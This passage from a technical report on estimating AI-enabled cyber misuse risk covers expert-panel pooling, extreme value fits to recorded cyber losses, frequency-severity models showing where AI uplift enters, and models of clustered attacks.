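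SaferAI's method keeps only the correlation that comes from differences between experts. Once the simulation has picked an expert, it draws each factor separately, so it assumes that an expert who has underestimated the number of attackers is no more likely to have underestimated attempts. If the same mistake affects all of an expert's answers, the true range is wider than the simulated one. To include this correlation, the analyst would have to ask experts questions such as "If there turn out to be ten times as many attackers as you expect, would you change your estimate of attempts?"

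The analyst also cannot simply average the panel's best guesses before multiplying the factors together. Murray and colleagues treat these guesses as the most likely values, and point out that averaging such values across experts and factors does not give a meaningful statistic of the total.

### What discussion does to the spread

Discussion can correct a misreading before the analyst has to choose a pooling rule. In the probabilistic Delphi method, experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Wilson and colleagues say the answers are expected to move closer together, but they do not measure whether this makes the answers more accurate. In the Sheffield method, the group goes further and tries to agree on one distribution, but a few vocal or senior people can dominate the process.

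If the expert who said 1,000 corrects a unit error, the arithmetic mean falls from 204 to about 4. It falls just as far if that expert defers to the other four without being persuaded, but then the panel loses its only warning about the tail. Because the final numbers look the same in both cases, the analyst should keep the first-round answers and record why any expert changed their answer.

Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the 40 panels that Cooke studied in 2025, agreement between experts did not predict how well a panel performed. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot each reached close agreement, but on different numbers, so at least one group was wrong.

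Wilson and colleagues treat the experts' answers as data and allow for experts with similar reasons giving similar answers, so that a large group does not outvote a small one just because it is larger. In a simulated example, eight experts put the chance that a pump would fail in a flood at 33–49%, and two put it at 9% and 11%. The plain average was 35%, and their method gave 30%. On 45 older panels from Delft, the method almost certainly had a better average score than equal weights, but was only about 66% likely to have a better one than performance weights.

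For a misuse panel, such grouping could raise the estimate. If the four experts who said 2, 3, 5 and 10 all relied on the same published figure, an analyst might count them as one opinion with an average of 5. Averaging that opinion with the fifth expert's would give about 500 instead of 204.

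## Measuring the tail of recorded cyber losses

A pooled estimate of damage depends mostly on its tail, which is the part experts know least about. But damage, unlike failed attempts or inactive criminal groups, leaves records, and insurers, police forces and data vendors have logged thousands of losses. Extreme value theory is a standard way to estimate a tail from such records. Some researchers have applied it to cyber losses and found a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite, while others have found a finite mean.

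### Fitting a tail step by step

The analyst first chooses a threshold, u, and looks only at the losses above it. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If a loss X is above u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y is

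P(X − u > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a scale in dollars and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail eventually falls like that of a Pareto with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the curve is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

A low threshold leaves more losses to fit, but the generalized Pareto curve may not describe them well, while a high threshold leaves too few losses for a reliable estimate. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning, describes this trade-off.

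Suppose an analyst has 200 recorded losses and sets u at $10 million. Ten losses are larger: 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 20, 25, 30, 50 and 100 million dollars. The simplest estimate of ξ, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, is the average logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold:

ξ = (1/k) × Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

where k is the number of losses above u. For these ten losses, ξ is 0.80 and α is therefore 1.25. The standard error is about ξ/√k, or 0.25, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.3 to 1.3. That range includes tails with a finite variance and tails with an infinite mean.

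Hill's formula assumes a pure Pareto tail, which makes β equal to ξu, or $8 million here. The usual alternative is to estimate ξ and β together by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair that makes the observed losses most probable.

One of the two plots analysts use to check the fit is a **Hill plot**. It shows the estimate of ξ for the largest two losses, the largest three and so on, each time using the next-largest loss as the threshold. Analysts look for a stretch where the estimate stays level. In the example, it stays between 0.75 and 0.86 from the largest two losses to the largest nine, although estimates from real data are rarely this stable.

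A **mean-excess plot** shows, for each possible threshold v, the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. If a generalized Pareto curve fits beyond u, the average is

e(v) = (β + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

In the tail, the average excess rises with the threshold along a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the point beyond which the plot becomes straight. In the example, the average excess is $19 million at a threshold of $10 million, $31 million at $20 million and $45 million at $30 million. These points lie close to a line with a slope of about 1.3, which would make ξ about 0.56, well below the Hill estimate. Small samples usually give estimates that are too low because they tend to miss the largest losses. When ξ is 1 or more, the true average excess is infinite at every threshold, but the plot for any sample still shows finite values.

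The fitted curve gives an estimate of losses beyond the record. If s is the share of all losses above u (here 5%), the loss that a share q of attacks exceeds is

x = u + (β/ξ) × [(s/q)^ξ − 1]

For one attack in 1,000, x is $229 million, more than twice the largest recorded loss. The average of all losses beyond x is

(x + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

which exists only if ξ is below 1. Here it is five times x, or about $1.1 billion.

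Now suppose that loss number 201 is $300 million. The Hill estimate of ξ rises to 1.03, and one attack in 1,000 is now estimated to cost more than about $630 million. Because ξ is above 1, the estimated average loss beyond that point is infinite. Any new loss above about $208 million would have pushed ξ over 1.

### Tail estimates from breaches, claims and complaints

The earliest estimates measured data breaches by the number of people affected. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 stolen identities, breach sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1 across more than three orders of magnitude. A more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, fitted better below 70,000, but above that the power law was sufficient.

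Maillart and Sornette link the low α to the sizes of organisations. A few organisations are enormous, and the largest breaches grow roughly as the 1.3 power of the number of employees, so the largest breaches are more unequal in size than the organisations. They also infer that once attackers are inside an organisation, stealing many identities takes about as much effort as stealing a few.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, extended the record to 2015 and found an even heavier tail. Their α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, though they also estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) instead found that breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. They used a decade of breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an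 American nonprofit. But they described breaches of all sizes, while Maillart and Sornette's power law starts at 70,000 records, so both results can be right.

Studies of financial losses also disagree. Eling and Wirfs (2019) selected 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses and let the tail vary with factors such as company size. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, cite that study for an α estimate between 0.6 and 0.7, close to published estimates for nuclear accidents. They add that no one can be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean, even when such a model fits best.

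*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database from Advisen, a company that collects reports of cyber incidents from news, courts and regulators. The database lists more than 132,000 events, but only 3,792, fewer than 3%, had both a loss in dollars and the company details that the study needed. Hill estimates for these losses implied an infinite mean in most industries and for most kinds of incident, with α typically below 0.5.

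The largest dataset points to a finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses complaints to the Gendarmerie, the French police force that covers mainly rural and suburban areas. It models ordinary losses with a lognormal distribution and the largest with a generalized Pareto, using an algorithm to choose the threshold between them. The algorithm set the threshold at €9,999, which 3.4% of losses exceeded, and estimated α at 1.24 (range 1.21 to 1.26). Fitting the large losses by maximum likelihood instead gave a ξ of 0.98 (range 0.93 to 1.04), which does not rule out an infinite mean.

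These datasets mostly describe losses at one victim at a time. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues studied events that hit several organisations at once, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. They used a language model to sort insurance claims and found over 150 such events. When they checked 600 claims by hand, four had the wrong label. They measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data.

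The recorded losses passed a goodness-of-fit test for a power law. The test fits a power law to the data, simulates many datasets from it and counts how often the simulated data fit a power law worse than the real data do. If this happens more than 10% of the time, a power law is plausible, although another curve might fit too. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7 to 0.85.

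Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024 would happen about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. Extending the trend behind that estimate to $1 trillion gives one event every 600 to 1,300 years. The median expert in GovAI's worm survey put the chance of a $1 trillion worm at about one in 1,000 per year. The two figures come from very different methods, but neither is strong evidence. The claims data used by Henderson and colleagues cover only five years, and their dollar estimate assumes that damage keeps growing in proportion to the number of victims.

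| Data | Size measured in | Tail index α | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 956 breaches, 2000–2008 | identities stolen | 0.7 | infinite |
| Breaches, 2000–2015 | records | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | finite only because of an upper limit |
| 1,579 incidents from an operational-loss database | money | 0.6–0.7 | infinite |
| 3,792 losses from Advisen, 2008–2020 | dollars | mostly below 0.5 | infinite |
| 60,985 French complaints, 2015–2019 | euros | 1.24 | finite |
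| 150+ events with several victims, 2020–2024 | victims | about 0.7–0.85 | infinite |

### Why the estimates disagree

**Records and dollars.** Breaches of personal data do not cost the same amount per record. According to research that Malavasi and colleagues cite, the logarithm of the cost rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of records, so the cost is proportional to records^γ for some power γ. The tail index for cost is then

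α (dollars) = α (records) / γ

If cost grows in proportion to records, γ is 1 and cost has the same α as records. If a breach ten times larger costs only about three times as much, γ is 0.5, and an α of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for dollars. The mean cost would then be finite even though the mean number of records is infinite.

Small incidents often go unrecorded. Maillart and Sornette note that tens of millions of Americans had infected home computers, but almost no thefts this small appeared in their data. The US health department publishes breaches of medical data only if they affect at least 500 people. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate of about 250 ransomware attacks for every complaint.

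A database that omits small losses makes large losses look more common than they are, but the shape of the tail above the threshold doesn't change. In the worked example, suppose the database contains only a tenth of the losses below $10 million. The true share of losses above the threshold would then be 0.5% instead of 5%, and the loss that one attack in 1,000 exceeds would fall from $229 million to $38 million. Average damage per attack would also fall, although α would still be 1.25.

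Large losses can also be missing from the records or understated. Insurance claims do not show losses below the deductible or beyond the policy limit, so Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of dollars. An analyst who treats a claim at the policy limit as the full loss will make the tail look too thin. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, a 2025 paper, cites several methods for estimating tails from data with such cut-offs.

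Dacorogna and colleagues tried several standard methods for choosing the threshold u on the same French complaints. The next table orders their results by threshold. Its last column gives the estimated average loss for the costliest 0.23% of complaints, as a multiple of the average loss for all complaints. In the recorded data, this multiple is 114.

| Share of complaints above u | Complaints above u | α | Average of the costliest 0.23% |
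|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | about 1,590 | 1.15 | 373 times the mean |
| 2.5% | about 1,540 | 1.17 | 331 times |
| 0.55% | about 340 | 1.37 | 159 times |
| 0.4% | about 240 | 1.47 | 130 times |
| 0.23% | about 140 | 1.61 | 119 times |

The estimate of α rises steadily with the threshold, from 1.15 to 1.61. The standard errors at the two ends are only about 0.03 and 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Either a lognormal, whose tail becomes thinner at larger sizes, or a power law that starts at a higher threshold would produce this pattern, and 140 complaints are too few to show which is right. Complaints also tend to cluster at round numbers, which causes jumps in the plots.

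Setting the threshold far too low can make α meaningless. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives estimates for each industry that start from its smallest recorded loss. For finance and insurance, that loss was $10, and one method put α at 0.107. At that value, about 15% of losses, or roughly 150 of the 1,027 on record, would exceed $460 million, which was actually the largest loss recorded. The estimate describes how losses spread between $10 and a few thousand dollars, and gives almost no information about catastrophic losses.

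Malavasi and colleagues also used very low thresholds for part of their study. For each of 14 incident categories, they chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalized Pareto curve. In eight categories, this meant using no threshold. But a test on a small sample rejects few curves, so passing it is weak evidence that the curve describes the tail.

The same study tested several curves on all the losses in each of the 14 categories. The lognormal and the generalized Pareto both passed in eight categories, each of which had at most 179 losses. In two categories with 624 and 719 losses, the lognormal passed and the generalized Pareto failed. This favours the lognormal as a description of all losses together, but there are too few extreme losses to rule out a power law in the tail.

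A few very large losses also affected which factors seemed to be linked to the severity of losses. Malavasi and colleagues first found links with company size, industry and type of incident. They then replaced each loss with its rank, so that a $5 billion loss counted as only one place above the next largest. Most of the links disappeared, including the one with type of incident.

### How the tail changes a price

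Insurers base their prices on the expected loss, which for large losses depends heavily on ξ. In a pure Pareto tail, losses above any high point x average x/(1 − ξ). That is about five times x with the ξ of 0.81 that Dacorogna and colleagues estimated with their own model, and about 59 times x with the 0.98 from maximum likelihood. Both estimates come from the same complaints, and few insurers could charge a price high enough to cover both.

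Malavasi and colleagues calculated what this means for a company with $1 billion in capital that wants to insure up to 10% of it. The premium was affordable for cover against the unauthorised use of personal information, where the company's estimated α was above 1. For malicious data breaches, where α was below 1, an insurer would have needed more than 480 million times the company's wealth to be willing to sell the policy. No insurer could be that large, so the result mainly shows how the model behaves when α is below 1.

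Peters and colleagues used the same database to measure how much such results depend on the largest recorded losses, which they had reason to distrust. Losses of a billion dollars or more are often rounded, combine many direct and indirect costs, and include court awards that the company may never pay in full. The researchers therefore recalculated ξ with a version of Hill's formula that leaves out some of the largest losses. They then estimated the highest premium a cautious company would pay, the price at which it expects to be equally well off with or without the policy.

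The table shows the largest fall in the premium for each of the five industries with the most recorded losses.

| Industry | Largest fall in premium | Highest premium ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% | 7 |
| Administrative and support services | 93% | 14 |
| Information | 99.3% | about 140 |
| Professional services | 99.5% | 200 |
| Public administration | 99.6% | 250 |

In finance and administrative services, ξ fell well below 1 once the researchers removed a few losses. In the other three industries, the tail stayed heavy, and the estimates varied with the number of losses they removed.

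Leaving out suspicious records makes sense if they are wrong, but if they are right, it removes most of the evidence about the tail and makes the premium too low. Dacorogna and colleagues instead read the 1,100 largest complaints one by one. They found few errors, and 90% of those were missing decimal points, such as €500.00 recorded as €50,000. Checking large losses individually takes longer than trimming them, but it corrects mistakes without deleting genuine ones.

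Insurers normally manage large risks by covering many of them at once, but this stops working when the mean loss is infinite. Chen and colleagues prove that if independent losses follow a Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, an insurer with a small share of each has a higher chance of losing more than any given amount than one that takes a single loss in full. Peters and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated the five industries. The loss that a combined portfolio would only rarely exceed was 1.3 to 1.9 times the average of the equivalent losses for the separate industries, whereas diversification would normally make it smaller.

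### Using a fitted tail in a misuse estimate

An analyst can fit a distribution to recorded losses, test its tail against the data, and use that tail shape for the baseline damage in a misuse model. The fit can also show when an expert's estimate of extreme losses would require a tail far heavier or thinner than any on record.

Because published estimates of α differ so much, the analyst should run the model with several values. In the earlier example, with 100 successful attacks a year and 5% costing more than $10 million, an attack costing over $1 billion would happen about once every 63 years if α is 1.25 and once every eight years if α is 0.8.

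The recorded losses also have to resemble the attacks in the model. Most of the French complaints are about fraud against individuals, so their tail is a poor guide to ransomware. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach grows with the size of the organisation. SaferAI's scenario covers only companies with 75 to 250 employees, so a tail for companies of all sizes would exaggerate its largest losses. For a worm, the analyst would need data on events with many victims, like those that Henderson and colleagues collected.

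There is some evidence that the shape of the tail can stay the same while the number of attacks changes. In Maillart and Sornette's data, the rate of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of breach sizes hardly changed. An analyst could therefore keep the fitted shape and adjust the number of attacks separately. But the shape may not always stay the same, since Wheatley and colleagues found that α fell up to 2015.

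Loss records contain no information about the other quantity factors. A list of 100 losses could come from 10 groups that each made 200 attempts or from 1,000 groups that each made two, with one attempt in 20 succeeding in both cases. Failed attempts do not appear in the records. If AI doubled the number of attempts, a billion-dollar loss would come every 32 years instead of every 63, but the fitted curve does not show whether AI will do so.

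## Frequency and severity models, and where AI uplift enters them

A fitted tail describes how much harm a successful attack causes, but estimating yearly harm also requires the number of successful attacks. Insurers combine the two in a frequency-severity model to calculate the exceedance probability, which is the chance that a year's harm exceeds a given amount. In this model, the same amount of AI uplift can have very different effects on the chance of a disaster, depending on which risk factor it raises.

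### Building the model

If N attacks succeed in a year and cost X₁, X₂ and so on, the year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, list the usual assumptions. All losses follow the same distribution, no loss affects another, and the number of losses has no connection with their size. Then:

- mean(S) = mean(N) × mean(X)
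- variance(S) = mean(N) × variance(X) + variance(N) × mean(X)²

The first formula restates the misuse risk equation, with attackers × attempts × probability of success as the mean of N and damage per attack as the mean of X. The second formula adds year-to-year variation, which SaferAI's simulation leaves out.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the same model to study catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They point out that an analyst has to know something about what could go wrong before choosing a loss distribution. Cyberattacks meet this condition better than most AI harms because there are thousands of recorded losses.

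The simplest model for the number of attacks is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that attacks arrive independently at a known rate. With an average of 100 attacks a year, nineteen years out of twenty have between about 80 and 120. Real attacks cluster more than this, for example when a new exploit circulates. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (Van Oirbeek, 2026), a paper on insurance claims, shows that multiplying a Poisson rate by a random shock from a gamma distribution produces a negative binomial distribution. If the shock has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is still 100 attacks a year, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 51.

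The model also needs a distribution for the size of losses. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed in an average year. Eighty cost less than $1 million, and the other 20 follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million. A simulation of the large losses has four steps:

1. Draw the number of large losses from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20.
2. For each loss, draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculate the loss as $1 million × r^(−1/α).
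3. Add up the losses to get the year's total.
4. Repeat for 100,000 imaginary years and count the share of years in which the total exceeds the chosen amount.

If three of the random numbers are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.002, the losses at α = 1 are $2 million, $10 million and $500 million. At α = 0.8, the same numbers give $2.4 million, $18 million and $2.4 billion.

Simulation is slow when the tail is heavy. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) compares it with three other methods and estimates that simulating the one-in-1,000-year total to five digits would have taken several days on the computers of the time. The faster methods have trouble with risks that depend on each other, which simulation handles easily.

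### When one loss decides the year

For very large amounts, an analyst can replace the simulation with a short formula:

P(S > x) ≈ E[N] × P(X > x)

Here E[N] is the average number of losses. In the example, with α = 1, the chance that a year's total exceeds $1 billion is about 20 × 1/1,000, or 2%, which is about once every 50 years. The formula works because, when losses are heavy-tailed, a huge total almost always comes from one huge loss rather than many moderately large ones. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013), a paper on bank losses from fraud, errors and system failures, derives the formula from this property.

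The formula holds if the losses are independent and come from the same heavy-tailed distribution, and if very high counts are extremely rare. Poisson and negative binomial counts both meet the last condition. Only the average count appears in the formula, so disagreement among experts about how much attacks cluster does not affect their estimates of the far tail, as long as the size of each loss is independent of the count.

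The amount x also has to be far above an ordinary year's total. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* tests the formula with 100 losses a year from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. With σ = 2, one year in 1,000 has a total above 5,853. The formula gives about 5,060, and adding the average yearly total of 739 brings the estimate to about 5,800. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance would give only about 2,430. With σ = 1, the tail is much thinner and the formula gives 71, which is less than the average yearly total of 165.

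### Where the uplift enters

If the large losses follow a Pareto distribution that starts at u, and λ of them happen in an average year, then

losses above x per year = λ × (u/x)^α

AI can increase this rate by leading to more successful attacks (a higher λ), making every large loss bigger by the same factor (a higher u), or making the tail heavier (a lower α). The table shows how many times more often billion-dollar losses happen in the example, where $1 billion is 1,000 times u.

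| Change | Baseline α = 0.7 | Baseline α = 1.0 | Baseline α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every large loss twice as big | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| α falls by 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling the number of attacks doubles the rate of losses above any given size, whatever the shape of the tail. Doubling every loss multiplies that rate by 2^α, because a loss that used to be $500 million now reaches $1 billion, and α determines how common such losses were. Lowering α by 0.2 multiplies the rate of losses above x by (x/u)^0.2, where u is the threshold at which the tail begins. With u at $1 million, this factor grows from about 1.6 at $10 million to 4 at $1 billion and 10 at $100 billion, if losses have no upper limit.

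The drop in α is also the hardest change to notice. If α falls from 1.0 to 0.8, billion-dollar losses happen every 13 years on average instead of every 50, but the median of the 20 large losses rises only from $2 million to $2.4 million.

Most arguments about AI and cybercrime concern frequency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. Murray and colleagues distinguish "volume uplift" (more attacks) from "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success), and both raise λ. They use "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger or better defended victims, which could raise u or lower α.

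Their simulated experts' estimates showed no clear sign of target uplift in ransomware. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For critical infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones. Because the simulated experts tended to give low estimates for quantities, the ransomware result is only weak evidence that AI will leave loss sizes unchanged.

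AI could also make the tail heavier without changing most attacks. Suppose the 20 large losses a year have α = 1, and AI adds one more a year from a new kind of attack with α = 0.7. The number of large losses rises by 5%, but billion-dollar losses become 40% more frequent. An expert asked only about the number of attacks would report an uplift of 1.05.

The risk equation does not show these differences because doubling any factor doubles expected harm. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the uplift among the four factors. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its ratio to the baseline. No factor consistently contributed the most, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. For very large losses, the analyst would have to multiply the logarithm for damage by α, so damage would count for less than frequency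 if α is below 1 and for more if α is above 1.

### Which disagreements matter for the tail

The same example can show which disagreements between experts matter. In this table, the first expert believes that α is 1.25 and that the 80 ordinary attacks cost $100,000 each on average. Each other row changes one belief.

| What the expert believes | Median large loss | Expected harm per year | A billion-dollar loss every |
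|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's estimate | $1.7 million | $108 million | 280 years |
| Ordinary attacks cost $400,000 | $1.7 million | $132 million | 280 years |
| Attacks succeed 1.5 times as often | $1.7 million | $162 million | 190 years |
| Four times as many attackers | $1.7 million | $432 million | 70 years |
| Every large loss is four times as big | $7.0 million | $408 million | 50 years |
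| α is 1.05 | $1.9 million | $428 million | 70 years |

Disagreements about the cost of ordinary attacks affect estimates of losses in a typical year, but not estimates of the tail. The same is true of disagreements about how many small thefts AI makes possible, if none could cost more than $1 million. Disagreements about the chance of success change tail estimates proportionally, but they are usually small.

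The experts in the last three rows expect roughly the same yearly harm for different reasons, and records could settle some of their disagreements faster than others. If there were four times as many attackers, insurers would see about 80 large losses in the first year instead of 20. If every large loss were four times as big, they could see it in the median almost as quickly. The standard error of α is still about 0.09 after 200 large losses, so telling an α of 1.25 from one of 1.05 would take about ten years of records, and criminals' methods would probably change in that time.

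An analyst should therefore ask the panel separate questions about ordinary attacks and typical large losses, in addition to the tail question described earlier. Experts who estimate only average damage could agree on $4 million per attack and still disagree sharply about the tail.

### What the model makes steadier

If AI changes only the number of successful attacks, the frequency of losses of every size changes by the same factor, because u and α cancel out of the ratio to the baseline. In the example, the baseline ranges from a billion-dollar loss every six years at α = 0.7 to one every 280 years at α = 1.25, but a 1.5-fold rise in successful attacks produces a 1.5-fold rise in billion-dollar losses in both cases. An analyst can therefore estimate the ratio without knowing how heavy the tail is, although the number of extra disasters still depends on the baseline.

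The model also lets analysts use separate evidence for frequency and size. Malavasi and colleagues fit separate equations for the rate, scale and tail index of large losses, and each can depend on the year and a company's characteristics. In their data, the number of recorded events rose from 2008 to 2014 and then appeared to fall, while the mean and median loss kept rising. A single figure for yearly losses would combine these two trends.

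*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) cites a rise of about 40% in reported cyber insurance claims in 2024, and nearly twice as many malicious attacks as before the pandemic. If the distribution of loss sizes stayed the same, 40% more claims would mean 40% more billion-dollar losses. The paper also reports that large losses have become more frequent and more severe, so the distribution may have changed.

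Evidence about the size of losses is hard to interpret without evidence about their frequency. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund report that found extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Large losses might have become four times as costly, but more frequent attacks would also produce bigger extremes, because the largest of many losses tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For a Pareto tail, the loss that happens once in a given number of years grows in proportion to λ^(1/α), so quadrupling it would take a 2.6-fold rise in frequency if α is 0.7 and a 5.7-fold rise if α is 1.25.

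### Where the assumptions fail

Murray and colleagues left out the possibility that more criminals will try an attack once it works more often. If that happens, frequency will rise by more than the chance of success does. But some of the study's simulated experts predicted that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attempts. The frequency-severity model can represent either outcome, but the analyst has to estimate how strongly attackers respond to a higher chance of success, and experts who consider each factor separately don't provide that estimate.

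**Frequency and size rise together.** Suppose that in half of all years defences are strong and 50 attacks cost $1 million each, and in the other half defences are weak and 150 attacks cost $3 million each. Yearly harm is then either $50 million or $450 million. There are 100 attacks in an average year, and the average attack costs $2.5 million. Multiplying these averages gives the correct expected harm of $250 million a year. But a model that treats size as independent of the count would put harm in the bad years at about $375 million instead of $450 million.

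Real breach data provide evidence of this pattern. Awiszus and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Sun, Xu and Zhao, which found that companies with more hacking breaches also tend to have larger ones, and that the link is especially strong at the extremes. A likely reason is that some companies protect themselves better than others.

**One vulnerability hits many victims.** Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a claim every year. The insurer expects 10 claims a year and, if they are independent, will practically never see 50. Now suppose each client has a 0.5% chance of a claim of its own, and once every 20 years a flaw in shared software hits a tenth of the clients. The average is still 10 claims a year, but one year in 20 has about 100. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that insurers have to hold much more capital when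 losses vary more, even if the expected loss stays the same.

Such events account for a real share of claims. Henderson and colleagues linked more than 5,000 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to just over 150 events, or roughly 30 claims per event. An earlier study had classed four events from this period as catastrophes, and all four are among the ten with the most victims after adjusting for the amount of data in each year. They are the CrowdStrike update and the incidents involving MOVEit (file-transfer software), Change Healthcare (medical payments) and CDK Global (software for car dealers).

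The simplest repair is to let N be the number of events and X the total damage to all victims of an event. The single-loss formula then works again, with the heavier tail of multi-victim events, but every risk factor must use the same unit. Murray and colleagues had this problem with phishing, where one campaign can reach thousands of targets. They assumed that the steps shared by the whole campaign always succeed and modelled only the attacks on single targets. This keeps the calculation simple but removes one way in which many attacks could succeed or fail together.

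### Shared shocks, copulas and self-exciting counts

When analysts cannot avoid dependence by choosing a different unit, they usually add one of three things to the model.

A **common shock** is a random event that changes the rate of attacks on many victims at once, such as the discovery of a flaw in widely used software. Attacks are independent given the rate, but the rate varies. Awiszus and colleagues note that counts of attacks in neighbouring periods are correlated in real data, which a randomly varying rate can reproduce but a Poisson process with a fixed rate cannot. *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (2020) models a shock that raises claims in two lines of insurance at the same time. In this model, further attacks raise the rate again, and the effect of each shock or attack fades over time.

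A **copula** is a function that links several quantities while leaving the distribution of each unchanged. Sun, Xu and Zhao linked the number of breaches at a company with their size using the Gumbel copula, under which the highest values of two quantities tend to occur together. Other researchers have used copulas for data breaches and for losses at different companies. Awiszus and colleagues point out that a copula imposes a pattern of dependence without modelling its cause. This is a disadvantage when estimating AI uplift, because a pattern fitted to past attacks may not hold once AI changes how attackers work. Murray and colleagues considered copulas for cases where the reason for a link is unknown, but left them out for simplicity.

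A **Hawkes process** is a model in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted one to 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database of cyberattacks. The rate on any day is

rate = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ × days since each past attack)

The ratio m/δ is the average number of further attacks that one attack triggers directly. Its estimated value was 0.61, and the estimated base rate was 2.7 attacks a day. Since triggered attacks can trigger others, the average total is 2.7/(1 − 0.61), or about 6.9 attacks a day. This clustering would raise the standard deviation of the yearly count to about 130 attacks, compared with 50 for a Poisson process with the same average.

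Attacks may cluster because criminals react to the same news, as well as because one attack leads to another. To separate the two, Boumezoued and colleagues added a term for newly published software vulnerabilities. With the largest database, which listed about 49 relevant vulnerabilities a day, their estimate of the average number of further attacks each attack triggers fell from 0.61 to 0.36. Much of what had looked like one attack leading to another was probably a shared response to new flaws. In a simulated example with a true value of 0.71, leaving out the outside events gave an estimate of 1.04, and any value above 1 implies that attacks multiply without limit.

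The model also fitted the data better with a larger database. A statistical test rejected the version that used only vulnerabilities named in Hackmageddon. The version based on a list of all vulnerabilities known to have been exploited passed narrowly, and the one with the largest database passed comfortably. Boumezoued and colleagues then simulated 2022 10,000 times and compared the simulated counts with the actual count. Larger databases made the simulated counts vary less but hardly changed their average, so the choice of database matters more for an insurer's reserves than for its prices.

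The model can represent one kind of AI uplift, an increase in the number of published vulnerabilities. If AI doubled that number and nothing else changed, the fitted values imply about 46% more attacks. This assumes that each new flaw would attract as many attacks as before, although defenders could also use AI to fix flaws faster. The model also counts attacks, not victims. For example, Hackmageddon lists 30 attacks that used the log4j flaw in widely used Java software, and gives the target of 14 only as "Multiple Organizations".

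If loss sizes stayed the same, 46% more attacks would mean 46% more billion-dollar losses. If the extra flaws were mostly in software that thousands of companies share, attacks would hit more victims at once, and billion-dollar losses could increase by much more.

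## Caps on the largest loss, and what to report when the average is unstable

Most of the tails fitted to cyber losses have an infinite mean, so the expected harm in a frequency-severity model is also infinite. Other kinds of loss have the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a study of banks' operational losses in which α was below 1 in six of eight business lines. Since no real attack can cost an infinite amount, analysts usually make the average finite by setting a cap, H, on the largest possible loss.

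### Four ways to apply a cap

Suppose that losses start at u = $1 million, that α is 0.7 and that no attack can cost more than $100 billion.

**Truncation** removes every loss above H and shares out its probability among the smaller ones. The mean becomes

mean = α/(1 − α) × u^α × (H^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (1 − (u/H)^α)

which is about $71 million in this example. An analyst can also count every loss above H as a loss of exactly H, as an insurer would with a policy limit. That raises the mean to $103 million, because the largest losses shrink to H instead of disappearing.

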